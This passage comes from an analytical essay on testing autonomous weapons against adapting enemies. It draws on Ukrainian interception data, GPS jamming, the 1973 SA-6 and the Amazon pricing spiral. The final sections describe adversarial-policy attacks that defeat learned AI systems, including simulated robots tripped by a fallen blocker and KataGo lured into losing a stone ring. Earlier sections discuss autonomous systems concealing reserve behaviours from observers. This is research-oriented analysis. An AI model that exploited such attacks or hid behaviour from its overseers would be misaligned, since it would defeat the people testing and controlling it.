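The same arithmetic applies to the patrol boats in the strait. Suppose a boat's software loses track of any vessel that has its lights in a certain arrangement, and one vessel in a million happens to have them that way. A boat that meets 50 vessels a day would meet one of these about once in 55 years. A navy that tested the software in 100,000 randomly chosen encounters would have a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the flaw.

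An enemy who learns of the arrangement, by luck, spying or experiment, can fit the lights to all its vessels. If *s* is the share of encounters in which someone deliberately shows the lights, and *r* is the chance that the trick works, then

failure rate = (1 − *s*) × 1/1,000,000 + *s* × *r*

If an enemy shows the lights in 1 per cent of encounters and they work half the time, the boat fails in about 1 in 200 encounters, 5,000 times the rate the navy expected. If the enemy always shows them and they always work, the boat fails in every encounter.

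Repairs also help less against an enemy. Suppose the software has 100 such flaws, each with its own one-in-a-million trigger, and engineers fix 99 of them. In ordinary traffic, the failure rate drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, so the boat is 100 times safer. The repairs give no protection against an enemy who already knows the remaining flaw, though they may still help against one who doesn't, because one flaw is harder to find than a hundred.

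### Ballistic missiles over Ukraine

Ukraine's air defence provides an unusually detailed public record of how a success rate can change in war. A ballistic missile climbs under rocket power, then dives at several times the speed of sound. The Patriot is the only system in Ukrainian service that can stop Russia's main ballistic missiles. Its radar tracks the missile, its computer predicts its path, and the battery fires an interceptor towards the point where the interceptor and missile should meet.

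In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Ukraine had intercepted 37 per cent of ballistic missiles in August but only 6 per cent in September, although Russia had launched fewer. The Center for Information Resilience in London compiled the figures from Ukrainian air force reports, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine's Patriot Defenses* (2025). Ukrainian and Western officials said that Russia had modified its Iskander-M and Kinzhal missiles to dive steeply or swerve just before impact. The US Defense Intelligence Agency also blamed missiles that change course. One Western official said the first sign of the upgrade was the fall in interceptions.

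*Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective* (Tyshchenko, 2025) reports two causes given by the air force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, who said the problem was not new. The Patriot works automatically against ballistic missiles, and it is harder for its software to calculate where to intercept them now that they oscillate as they approach. Russia can also attack from several directions, and one battery's radar cannot cover them all.

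RUSI's *Iskander*, a 2025 commentary by Sam Cranny-Evans and Sidharth Kaushal for the Royal United Services Institute in London, weighs three explanations:

- A steeper flight path. Firing the missile higher costs range but brings it down faster. The force available for a turn grows with the square of the speed, so a missile that is twice as fast can turn with four times the force. The authors find this plausible, with the reservation that the newest Patriot interceptor has hit much faster targets in tests.
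- Better decoys. An Iskander can release six decoys, and new software might help them deceive the interceptor's radar. This would fit the reports of a software upgrade, but there is no direct evidence for it.
- Larger coordinated attacks. The authors doubt this one, because Ukraine has faced such attacks since the war began and seems to stop a larger share of Iskanders when more of them arrive together.

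Each cause would require a different change to a tester's simulator. The fall in the interception rate shows that the distribution has changed, but it doesn't show which part of it changed.

Over a longer period, the rate has risen and fallen several times. The table combines the Financial Times figures, RUSI's counts and figures for 2026. The 2026 figures come from Ukraine's defence ministry, as reported by the news site Pressorg24 (2026); from Axe's *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?* (2026); and from The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

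| Period | Missiles intercepted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January to early summer 2025 | 20 of 128 (16%) | RUSI |
| August 2025 | 37% | The Moscow Times |
| September 2025 | 6% | The Moscow Times |
| 1–24 October 2025 | 14 of 78 (18%) | RUSI |
| June 2026, massed attacks only | 40% | Pressorg24 |
| October 2026 | 7% | Axe |
| September to late November 2026 | 26 of about 331 (8%) | The New Voice of Ukraine |

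August 2025 was an unusually good month, so the fall from 37 to 6 per cent looks steeper than it would if measured from the 16 per cent of earlier that year. RUSI also gives 37 per cent, but for June to September as a whole. If the Financial Times was right about August and September, either June and July were better still or the two analyses counted differently.

### What the interception figures cannot show

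None of these percentages is the Patriot's success rate. Wilk and Żochowski (2025), in *Mutual attacks on border energy infrastructure*, an analysis for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, point out that Russia aims many of its missiles at places with no Patriot nearby, where the chance of an interception is close to zero. For example, suppose that Patriots always stop 60 per cent of the missiles aimed at places they protect:

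- if Russia aims 60 per cent of its missiles at protected places, Ukraine stops 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the total;
- if Russia aims only 10 per cent at them, Ukraine stops 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 per cent.

In this invented case, a different choice of targets produces almost all of the reported fall, with no change to the missile or the Patriot. The actual fall probably had several causes. Ihnat confirmed that the modified missiles had made Patriots less effective, and RUSI's data show a decline around cities where a Patriot was known to be present. Wilk and Żochowski add that Ukraine periodically ran short of interceptors.

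That shortage seems to explain much of the record for late 2026. The Pentagon was holding up about 60 Patriot interceptors, including some that European countries had already paid for, according to the Financial Times as cited by The New Voice of Ukraine. Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) links the wider shortage to the war in Iran, which used up many interceptors. Raufoglu, in *Ukraine Critically Short Of Air Defenses*, describes a large overnight attack in August 2026 in which Ukraine stopped no missiles. Yet President Volodymyr Zelensky said in Militarnyi's *Zelensky* (2026) that the defenders stopped 60 per cent of the ballistic missiles in one September attack on Kyiv. A battery with no interceptors fails however well its software predicts the missile's path, so these failures are weak evidence of whether the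 engineers' model of the missile is still correct.

Interceptions also cluster, which an average doesn't show. If each of eight missiles had an independent 37 per cent chance of being stopped, all eight would get through in about one attack in 40, and all eight would be stopped in about one in 2,800. The real results are much more extreme. Between June and September 2025, RUSI counted 50 attacks with 179 missiles. Ukraine stopped none in 36 of the attacks, but shot down all eight in one. Six engagements produced 52 of the 67 interceptions. Missiles in one attack face the same battery, crew and stock of interceptors, so they tend to succeed or fail together. An analyst who treated them as 179 independent trials would be far too confident in the result.

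Even the totals depend on what people count. The New Voice of Ukraine's 26 interceptions seem to leave out the Zircon, a hypersonic cruise missile, although the estimate of 331 launches includes 83 hypersonic missiles. The defence ministry lists Zircons separately, and its reports *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) and *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) add eight for September and one for October. Including these nine raises the share intercepted from 8 to about 11 per cent. Russia does not publish its launches, and the Ukrainian air force has not released the total for these months, so the 331 is an outside estimate.

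### An artillery shell that passed its jamming test

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer towards its target. DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, a 2014 report by the Pentagon's testing office, found that the latest version met its accuracy requirement whether or not testers jammed the GPS signal. In trials in the Arizona desert, half of all the shells landed within 2 metres of the target, while the requirement was 10 metres. The shell was 97 per cent reliable, above the required 90 per cent.

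Ukrainian gunners later used Excalibur against an army with its own jammers. In *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, Patt (2024) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the shell hit its targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it (quoted in Isegoria's blog post *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system*, 2024). Six weeks later, he said, the figure was 6 per cent, because the Russians had adapted their electronic warfare. The average number of shells needed per hit had therefore risen from about 1.4 to about 17.

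The two results don't contradict each other, because the testers in Arizona used the jammers they had, and the shell may well have been accurate against those. Patt's figures are also limited, since the passage does not give the number of shells or explain what counts as a hit. Ukraine may have fired a different version of the shell, and its gunners may have moved on to harder targets as the easy ones ran out.

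Patt added that a new weapon works at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. If that is roughly right, it limits what the 3/*n* rule can establish. If an artillery unit fired 20 new shells a day and none failed, after two weeks it would have fired 280, which would bound the failure rate at 3/280, or about 1 in 93. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, it would have to fire 3,000 shells, which would take 150 days. By then the enemy could have changed its jamming several times, and the early shots would no longer be evidence about the current risk. In general, if conditions stay the same for *w* days and a force has *m* encounters a day, the best bound it can reach is about 3/(*m* × *w*).

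### Can an attacker have a probability?

Terrorism specialists had a similar argument in the late 2000s. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security ranked biological threats using an event tree, a diagram that splits an attack into steps and gives each branch a probability. Some branches depended on nature or technology, such as whether a germ would survive in the air. Others depended on the terrorists' choices, such as which germ to use, and experts supplied probabilities for those too.

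The US National Research Council objected to this in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). Terrorists watch defenders and choose whatever serves their aims, so the council wanted the department to model them as intelligent adversaries. It advised against using the assessment in its existing form.

Louis Anthony Cox made a broader criticism the same year in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*. In that formula, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the chance it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. Cox argued that the three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that multiplying them ignores how they depend on each other, and that the resulting scores are a poor guide to where to spend money on defence.

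An invented example with two harbours shows how this can go wrong. Experts put the chance that attackers will choose the north harbour at 80 per cent, and the south harbour at 20 per cent. An attack on either succeeds half the time and does 100 units of damage:

- north: 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40;
- south: 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10.

Suppose 80 per cent of attacks are expected at a country's north harbour and 20 per cent at its south harbour, and each attack has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding and causing 100 units of damage. Multiplying probability of attack, success rate and damage for each harbour, then adding the results, gives an expected damage of 50. If the government spends its whole budget on the north harbour and cuts the success rate there to 10 per cent, the formula gives 8 + 10 = 18. But the attackers see the new guards and all go south, so the expected damage is still 1 × 0.5 × 100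 = 50. If the government had instead divided the budget and cut the success rate to 30 per cent at both harbours, the expected damage would be 30 wherever the attackers went, which is the kind of guarantee the minimax theorem provides.

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilities. They argued that a probability can express how unsure the defender is, even though the attackers may have already decided what to do. Analysts can also derive the probabilities from a model of what the attackers want, and revise them when the defences change. In the harbour example, analysts would ask the experts again after the guards had moved north. Ezell and colleagues did not think any single method would be enough.

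This defence is strong when someone has to divide a budget. The government in the example has to put its guards somewhere, so it will act as if it had assigned probabilities even if it refuses to write any down. Modelling the attackers' aims also requires guesses.

But the defence does not justify using the carmaker's method against an opponent. Anyone can check the frequency of violent cut-ins in a car's safety case by recording more traffic. An expert's 80 per cent for the north harbour is a belief about one group of people, who may read the experts' report and do the opposite. It may be the best number available for placing guards, but multiplying it by a precise test result still gives an imprecise answer. A claim that a weapon will fail less than once in a million encounters would need much firmer support.

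### What changes slowly

Traffic also changes over time, and carmakers keep up by monitoring their fleets. They can do this where an army could not, partly because traffic changes slowly compared with how fast data arrive. A fleet that drives five million miles a week reaches Kalra and Paddock's 275 million in about a year. Drivers also don't change their habits to find the car's weak points, so most changes don't expose them.

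An army collects data quickly on common weapons in a long war. Ukraine intercepted more than 8,000 drones and missiles in October 2026 alone. Its overall success rate against air targets has been surprisingly steady, and a forecast of 80 to 90 per cent would have done well. *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the rate at 84 per cent for September 2022 to October 2024, counting missiles and drones that went missing. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) gives 80 per cent for December 2025 and 90 per cent for March 2026. The rate for June's massed attacks was 89 per cent.

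This is probably the best evidence that enemy behaviour can support useful statistics, but most of the targets were drones, so the overall rate barely changes when ballistic missiles start getting through. The rate also held steady partly because Ukraine introduced new air defences and improved old ones while Russia sent more jet-powered drones, which leave less time for interception. A defence unchanged since 2022 might have done much worse. Because the rate reflects both sides adapting at about the same speed, a tester could not use it to predict how one fixed version of a weapon would perform.

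A missile's physical characteristics are more dependable than the enemy's decisions. In the CSIS data, a missile's speed and type were better predictors of whether Ukraine would stop it than the number or variety of missiles launched that day. CSIS warns that these are correlations, that the data come from Ukraine's own military reports, and that the defences were changing throughout. Still, faster missiles are likely to remain harder to hit whatever the enemy decides. RUSI also cites a Russian engineering association's 2019 article stating that the Iskander constantly changes course, especially as it nears its target. A tester who had read it six years before the reported fall could have included swerving missiles in the simulator, but could not have learned from it how many of the next month's missiles would swerve.

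Budgets and factories also limit an enemy. Axe reports that Russia can launch up to 190 ballistic missiles a month, and it can't increase that tenfold within a week. The defender's supplies grow slowly too. Lockheed Martin delivered just over 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025 and is aiming for a capacity of 2,000 a year by the end of 2030, according to the Associated Press. A planner can use these numbers to estimate how large an attack could be and how long the interceptors would last. An enemy's habits, such as its favourite targets and times of day, are less reliable because a commander can change them with one order.

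Limits on what an enemy can do therefore stay valid longer than estimates of how often it will do each thing. Estimating a failure rate requires both, since *p* in the importance-sampling formula is a frequency. The two navies in the strait have even less relevant data than Ukraine. They may have years of records of each other's patrols, which they could use to estimate how often the other's boats come too close in peacetime. But they have no records of how the boats behave once one of them has fired, so *n* is zero for that encounter and 3/*n* gives no bound.

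## Open driving data and concealed enemy systems

Researchers can study how people drive by filming them. A team in Aachen made the 2018 highD dataset by flying camera drones beside German motorways, recording the paths of about 110,000 vehicles in 16.5 hours. Drivers seldom notice a drone, so they drive as they normally would. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset holds more than 100,000 clips of 20 seconds each, about 570 hours, from the sensors on Waymo's cars. The nuScenes dataset has 1,000 clips of the same length from cars in Boston and Singapore. Researchers can download all three datasets.

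Regulators can also demand information from companies and fine them for leaving something out, a power nobody has over an enemy navy. In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered the makers and operators of automated cars to report crashes. Companies still keep much private, including their software and most of their driving logs. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the regulator. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise later paid penalties of $1.5 million and $500,000.

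Armed forces hide how their systems behave as well as the code that runs them. Secret code alone would not be the obstacle to validation. Waymo and Zoox cars share streets in San Francisco although neither company has seen the other's code, and engineers can't see what human drivers are thinking either. Each company can film the other's cars on any ordinary day, and those cars have no different way of driving held in reserve.

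### What a military tester has instead

A military tester works from a threat model, a description or simulation of what an enemy system can do. Intelligence officers assemble it from intercepted signals, photographs, captured equipment and informed guesses. GAO's *Better Planning And Management Of Threat Simulators And Aerial Targets Is Crucial* explains that a realistic test needs simulators and targets that duplicate the enemy's weapons as closely as possible, so the test can be no better than the intelligence behind them. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, thought this intelligence support needed to improve. More recently, DOT&E asked for outdoor ranges to have threat simulators that testers can reprogram quickly.

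Radar is an example of how such a model is built. An aircraft's warning receiver picks up a radio pulse and measures its frequency, its length and how often it repeats. It then compares these measurements with a library of known radars. If they match an entry, the crew learns which radar is pointed at them. Otherwise, analysts may study the recording later and add an entry.

Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023), in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, asked the people who do this work how long each step takes. The best case is an emergency update for one radar.

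| Step | Best case | Typical | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the signal | 24 hours | days to months | years |
| Analyse the signal | 1 hour or less | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Work out how to recognise the radar | days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Update the library | within 1 week | 6 months | the information never turns up |

Testing a software update for an F-16 fighter typically takes another year. These figures are estimates from interviews in 2020 and 2021, not measurements. The first step can be slow because it depends on the enemy switching the radar on while a suitable aircraft is listening. The US Air Force listed only 19 specialised aircraft for this work, nearly 60 years old, and commanders often cancel their long-term collection flights for something more urgent.

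A library can also hold only the kinds of characteristics that its designers provided for, so it may have no place for a new kind that an enemy invents. Some recent radars generate signals that nobody has recorded before and switch rapidly between them. Vedula and colleagues conclude that aircraft will have to update their own responses within seconds or minutes, eventually by machine learning in flight. That would help against an unfamiliar radar, but the aircraft would sometimes use a response that no tester had seen.

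Captured equipment provides some of the missing data. After the 1973 Middle East war, Israel gave the United States captured shoulder-fired SA-7 missiles, and American engineers used them in tests of two new aircraft. Engineers can learn the range, sensor and warhead size from a captured missile. They can learn less about how enemy crews use it, and nothing about the changes those crews make once they know it is missing.

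### Behaviour kept for wartime

The US military's manual on the radio spectrum, *JP 3-85* (2020), defines wartime reserve modes as characteristics and procedures of sensors, weapons and other systems that help in battle if opposing commanders don't know about them beforehand or misunderstand them. For example, a radar might have a frequency that its crew never uses in peacetime, or a jammer might have a signal that its owners save for the first day of a war.

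More peacetime recordings do not help to find such a mode, which is easy to show with Bayes' rule:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(recordings if there is a secret mode) / P(recordings if there is none)

Suppose a navy thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival's patrol boats have a secret mode. It records them for 10,000 hours and sees only ordinary behaviour. If the rival would have kept any such mode switched off during that time, the navy was equally likely to see this whether or not the mode exists. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 50%. The same amount of motorway footage would have settled a similar question about van drivers, because they don't hide manoeuvres for later use.

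A force can try to provoke a reaction instead. *JP 3-85* describes one version, electromagnetic probing, as sending signals into an opponent's devices to learn what they do. But an opponent who recognises the probe can respond in the ordinary mode or stage a misleading response. If a boat always turns away at 500 metres while rivals are filming, it might be following its real programming, or its owners might be staging the turn so that the rivals include it in their threat model.

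Autonomy makes this kind of deception easier because a program can carry out a secret procedure without rehearsing it. A human crew has to practise, and its members may talk or be overheard. Secrecy also limits testing, since the owners can't try out a reserve mode in open water where a rival is listening. In the strait, both boats might switch to modes that even their own navies had tried only in simulation or at closed sites.

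### The SA-6 in October 1973

When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, they had the SA-6, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile that Western forces had hardly encountered. Its batteries travelled on tracked vehicles, so they could move between reconnaissance flights. Israel knew that its neighbours had Soviet missiles, and its air force had prepared operations to destroy the batteries on both fronts. Israeli pilots had faced older types a few years earlier. American crews had jammed the older missiles over Vietnam, but had little or no experience with the SA-6.

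Israel lacked knowledge of the signals. The most specific account is an unsigned post on the flight-simulation forum SimHQ, which is a weak source. According to the post, too little was known before the war about the three frequencies of the SA-6's radar, or about the missile's ability to change frequency in flight to escape jamming. One of the Israelis' warning receivers did not cover the right band. Better evidence comes from what Israeli and American officers said about jamming. American officers offered a setting for the jamming pods that might distract the missile, but the Israelis didn't know how the missile would respond and left the setting off for fear that the missile would home in on the jammer.

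The air force also could not follow its plan to attack the missiles first, because the army was giving way and needed help at once. On 7 October Israel attacked the Syrian batteries without the helicopters meant to jam the radars and without up-to-date positions for the SA-6 missiles. It destroyed one battery but lost six Phantom fighters, and the Syrians heavily damaged ten more.

Phantoms flew 187 sorties that day and seven did not come back, or about one in 27. At that rate, a crew that flew 20 sorties would have had a 47 per cent chance of surviving them all:

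(1 − 7/187)²⁰ ≈ 0.47

Between 15 and 19 October, Israel lost only two Phantoms in 890 sorties, and the same calculation gives about 96 per cent. Most of the improvement came from new tactics and ground attacks rather than an electronic breakthrough. Israeli pilots worked out the tactics, while Israeli tanks crossed the Suez Canal and overran missile sites, which forced Egypt to pull others back. On the Syrian front, where the missiles stayed in place, Israel lost two Skyhawk attack aircraft in nine sorties on 17 October. On the Egyptian front, it lost none in 155 Skyhawk sorties that day. Nine sorties is a very small sample, but the contrast fits the rest of the record.

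Israel lost roughly 100 aircraft in less than three weeks, and the SA-6 accounts for only part of that. An American team that visited after the war examined 85 losses of Phantoms and Skyhawks. Missiles were involved in 43, guns alone caused 21, and enemy fighters caused three; the rest were unexplained. The team did not separate the SA-6 from other missiles. Many of the gun losses occurred because pilots were flying low to avoid missiles. Secrecy was also only one cause of the losses; CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) refers to the "prewar complacency and overconfidence" of Israel's ground and air forces.

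In November 1973 Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, told visiting American congressmen that the country had "no good answer now to the SA-6". Israel had found a makeshift answer after about ten days of war, but it did not demonstrate a convincing one until almost nine years later, in June 1982, when its air force defeated Syria's missile defences in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley.

More testing in September 1973 might not have helped. An Israeli test range could only have copied the enemy radar as Israel understood it, so a jammer could have passed every test there and still failed over the Suez Canal.

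### Why each side's own tests are not enough

When both sides use autonomous systems, neither knows how the other's will behave. Each navy in the strait has tested its boat only against a model of its rival's, so nobody has run the real boats, A and B, against each other, even in a simulator.

According to Scharre, to stay in control of an autonomous system, an operator has to be able to predict what it will do in the environment where it is used and correct it when it does something else. Here the other navy's boat, B, is part of boat A's environment. A's next move depends on B's last one, so an officer who cannot predict B cannot fully predict A, however well the officer knows A's code.

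The navies could in principle give their software to a neutral laboratory, which would run the two programs against each other and report only whether a fight broke out. But a navy that could submit many versions of its own boat's software would learn from these reports which approaches made the other boat shoot. Each navy would also have reason to submit different software from what it meant to use in war. Without a joint test, faults that arise only when the two boats interact can remain, and the clearest example of such a fault involves no weapons.

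### Two booksellers and a $23.7 million textbook

In April 2011 a member of a biology laboratory looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new ones, and the cheaper cost $1,730,045.91. The head of the laboratory, Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the reason by checking the page repeatedly. Each seller was using a program that set its price from the other's:

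- once a day, profnath's price became 0.9983 times bordeebook's;
- some hours later, bordeebook's price became 1.270589 times profnath's.

Both rules make some commercial sense. The first seller wanted to be very slightly cheaper. Eisen guessed that the second did not own the book and relied on its good seller reviews to attract a buyer. If so, it would have to buy profnath's copy and needed a margin.

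After one round of both rules, each price has grown by a factor of

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

Because the product is greater than one, the prices rise by about 27 per cent a day and double roughly every three days. After *t* rounds, a price is its starting value times 1.2684ᵗ. Bordeebook was asking about $2.2 million when the laboratory first looked. Ten rounds raise that to $23.7 million, the peak it reached on 18 April. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that profnath then noticed. The next day profnath's price was $106.23, and bordeebook's program lowered its own to $134.97.

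Neither seller could have found this by studying its own rule. Against a competitor with a fixed price, each program changes its price once and stops. A careful programmer might also have run the program against a copy of itself:

- two copies of profnath's rule give 0.9983² ≈ 0.9966, so prices slowly fall;
- two copies of bordeebook's rule give 1.270589² ≈ 1.6144, so prices explode.

Profnath would have learned to worry about prices that were too low. Bordeebook would have learned that its rule is dangerous alongside similar ones, but not that its actual competitor's rule was enough to cause runaway prices. Under Profnath's rule, prices run away if the other seller's program multiplies by more than 1/0.9983, or about 1.0017, and fall if it multiplies by less.

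Altmann and Sauer use this case as evidence that swarms of weapons could escalate without anyone intending it. The booksellers' programs escalated even though the booksellers were not hostile, and the problem has the same structure in both cases. Two programs react to each other, each is reasonable by itself, neither has an upper limit, and their owners have not coordinated.

The comparison holds less well in its details. A price can rise by 27 per cent any number of times, but a patrol boat has only a few steps between a warning and a missile, and a limited supply of missiles. Escalation between the boats could therefore stop by itself, as the price rises did not, though even one round might be too many. The prices also climbed in public over several weeks, and a seller could reverse the rise by typing in a new price. Altmann and Sauer point out that nobody bought the book, so there was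 no damage, whereas a navy cannot undo the sinking of a ship.

Secrecy is another difference. Eisen could deduce both sellers' pricing rules to several decimal places because Amazon displayed the prices and neither seller had a hidden mode. He and his colleagues immediately began considering how to exploit sellers whose next price they could predict. An enemy would do the same, so a navy has good reason not to let anyone watch its systems that closely.

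### What a long war reveals

War ends some of this concealment, because a force has to use its secret modes to benefit from them. The Israeli air force learned more about the SA-6 in two weeks than in the years before. The war in Ukraine has produced far more data. A Ukrainian system called OCHI collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews and had two million hours of it by December 2024. In January 2026 Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country would let its allies train AI models on its combat data.

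That is roughly 3,500 times as much video as there is driving in Waymo's motion dataset, and it addresses one complaint about military AI, that it lacks training data. A developer can use such footage to train a drone to recognize a tank under a net, in snow or half destroyed, and to check how often the drone gets it wrong. But the total hours of video don't measure how much of it shows encounters between autonomous systems. A drone that loses its radio link to jamming also stops sending pictures, so there is the least footage of some of the failures a tester most wants to study.

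Captured drones can reveal more than video does. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in June 2025 that the Russian V2U drone, which can search for and choose targets by itself, carried a commercially available Nvidia computing module. If engineers can also copy the software from a drone's memory, they can test their own vehicles against it as often as they like. This comes close to the joint test that no rival would agree to. The results are valid only until the enemy changes the software, and the changing interception rates over Ukraine suggest how soon they can go out of date.

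The data may also be a poor match for the war an ally is preparing to fight. Footage of Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields is useful to an army that expects to fight Russia there, but much less useful to a navy preparing for a different opponent at sea. The two navies in the strait have never fought, so they do not even have each other's wrecks to take apart.

### What rivals could tell each other

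Rivals have exchanged sensitive technical information before. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to broadcast most measurements from their missile test flights without encryption and to hand over recordings. Its successor, New START, provided for exchanges of flight-test data on up to five launches a year. For years, the two sides had thousands of warheads aimed at each other, yet judged that they were safer if the other side knew how their missiles flew. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

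Software is harder to share in this way than a missile's measurements, which describe a physical design that takes years to replace. Altmann and Sauer argue that no state would let others inspect the programs that run its weapons, and that inspection would prove little because the owner could change the software back within minutes.

They suggest keeping records instead, in a "glass box" on each weapon that would store everything passing between the system and its human operators. A state suspected of using autonomous weapons illegally would give the relevant records, in encrypted form, to an international body. The records are meant to prove that a person was in control, but similar records could help two navies work out why their boats had fired. The navies would have this information only after a first encounter, so it could only make later encounters safer.

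Promising limits before a confrontation could help, and the booksellers' arithmetic shows how little the navies would need to reveal. In an invented example, each navy's software sends out boats in proportion to the number it sees on the other side. If one sends 0.9 boats for every boat it sees and the other sends 1.2, the product is 1.08 and the confrontation grows. The navies can prevent this without publishing their rules. If both promise never to send more than 0.95 boats for each one they see, the product cannot exceed about 0.90, and the confrontation shrinks with every round. An enemy would learn less from this ceiling than from a trigger, because the ceiling does not reveal what provokes the boats or how to deceive them.

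The promise has to allow for mistakes. If fog or decoys make each navy count 10 per cent too many boats, the real factor for each becomes 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045. The product is then 1.09, so the confrontation grows even though both navies have kept their promise. With a ceiling of 0.8, the same error would give a product of 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.77, and the confrontation would still shrink. But each navy would then have to accept being outnumbered whenever the other moved first.

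## Opponents who search for weaknesses

A navy that tests its patrol boat in random encounters may come across a flaw by luck. An enemy can keep looking until it finds one, and one is enough. Suppose that one enemy tactic in 100,000 defeats the boat's software, and nobody knows which. If someone tries *n* tactics at random, the chance of hitting on a fatal one is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

- for a navy that runs 10,000 tests, this is about 10 per cent;
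- for an enemy that makes a million tries on a copy of the software, it is 99.995 per cent.

The navy sees a perfect record nine times out of ten, but the enemy almost certainly finds the flaw and can use it from then on.

An enemy that searches sensibly needs far fewer than a million tries. Suppose a tactic has five settings, such as speed, heading and distance, each with ten possible values, and one of the 100,000 combinations is fatal to the boat. If the enemy learns from a failed try only that the boat survived, it needs about 50,000 tries on average. If each try also shows whether the boat came closer to failing, and the enemy can improve each setting separately, it can work through one setting at a time and needs at most 5 × 10 = 50 tries. Real software is seldom this easy to search, but the enemy can still get a hint when the boat turns late or hesitates.

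### Robots that win by falling over

Reinforcement learning follows such hints automatically. A program tries actions, receives a reward when it does well, and gradually favours the actions that led to rewards. Researchers can reward the program when a particular system fails, so that it searches for ways to cause those failures. The way of acting it learns is called an adversarial policy.

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained attackers to find weaknesses in the programs controlling simulated two-legged robots. The target programs had learned by self-play, practising against opponents trained alongside them, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They could play against the target any number of times and observe its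 actions, but had no access to its neural network.

The target also never changed. Gleave and colleagues consider this realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Freezing keeps the test results valid, but it also lets an attacker treat the system as a fixed part of the environment and study it for as long as necessary.

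In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of the time, while an adversarial blocker won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It fell into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner, which could see this, fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of contests against the adversarial blocker but lost 78 per cent against the ordinary one, because the information that the adversarial blocker used to confuse it was also information that normally helped it.

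Strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. Blockers that moved at random, or did not move at all, won less than 1 per cent of the time. A tester who tried many odd opponents would have wrongly concluded that the runner could cope with any opponent.

The method worked less well in a sumo contest, where a robot that falls over loses at once. There, the attackers did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three targets. They also did poorly against simpler four-legged robots, possibly because an attacker with fewer joints has fewer ways to confuse its target.

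Retraining the runner against its attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. But a new attacker trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had before the retraining, by lying where the runner would trip over it. The retraining still made some progress, because tripping over an obstacle is a more ordinary failure than falling over at the sight of an opponent, as the runner had done before.

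### A Go program that beats professionals and loses to a trick

The robots were not especially capable, so a better AI might not have had this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones.

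The attackers had grey-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not read the numbers inside it. The first attack, which worked when KataGo was not looking ahead, tricked the program into passing too early, ending the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attacker won 99.9 per cent of games, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked the trick with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games it played against the protected version.

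The researchers repeated the search against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker won 97 per cent of games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players.

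Searching more positions per move helped KataGo, but not much. At 10 million positions per move, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. A single move at that setting takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, while a patrol boat under attack may have only seconds to respond.

The attacker is a terrible Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. A tester who chose opponents by their general strength would never have picked it. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, with many professionals among its users, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before.

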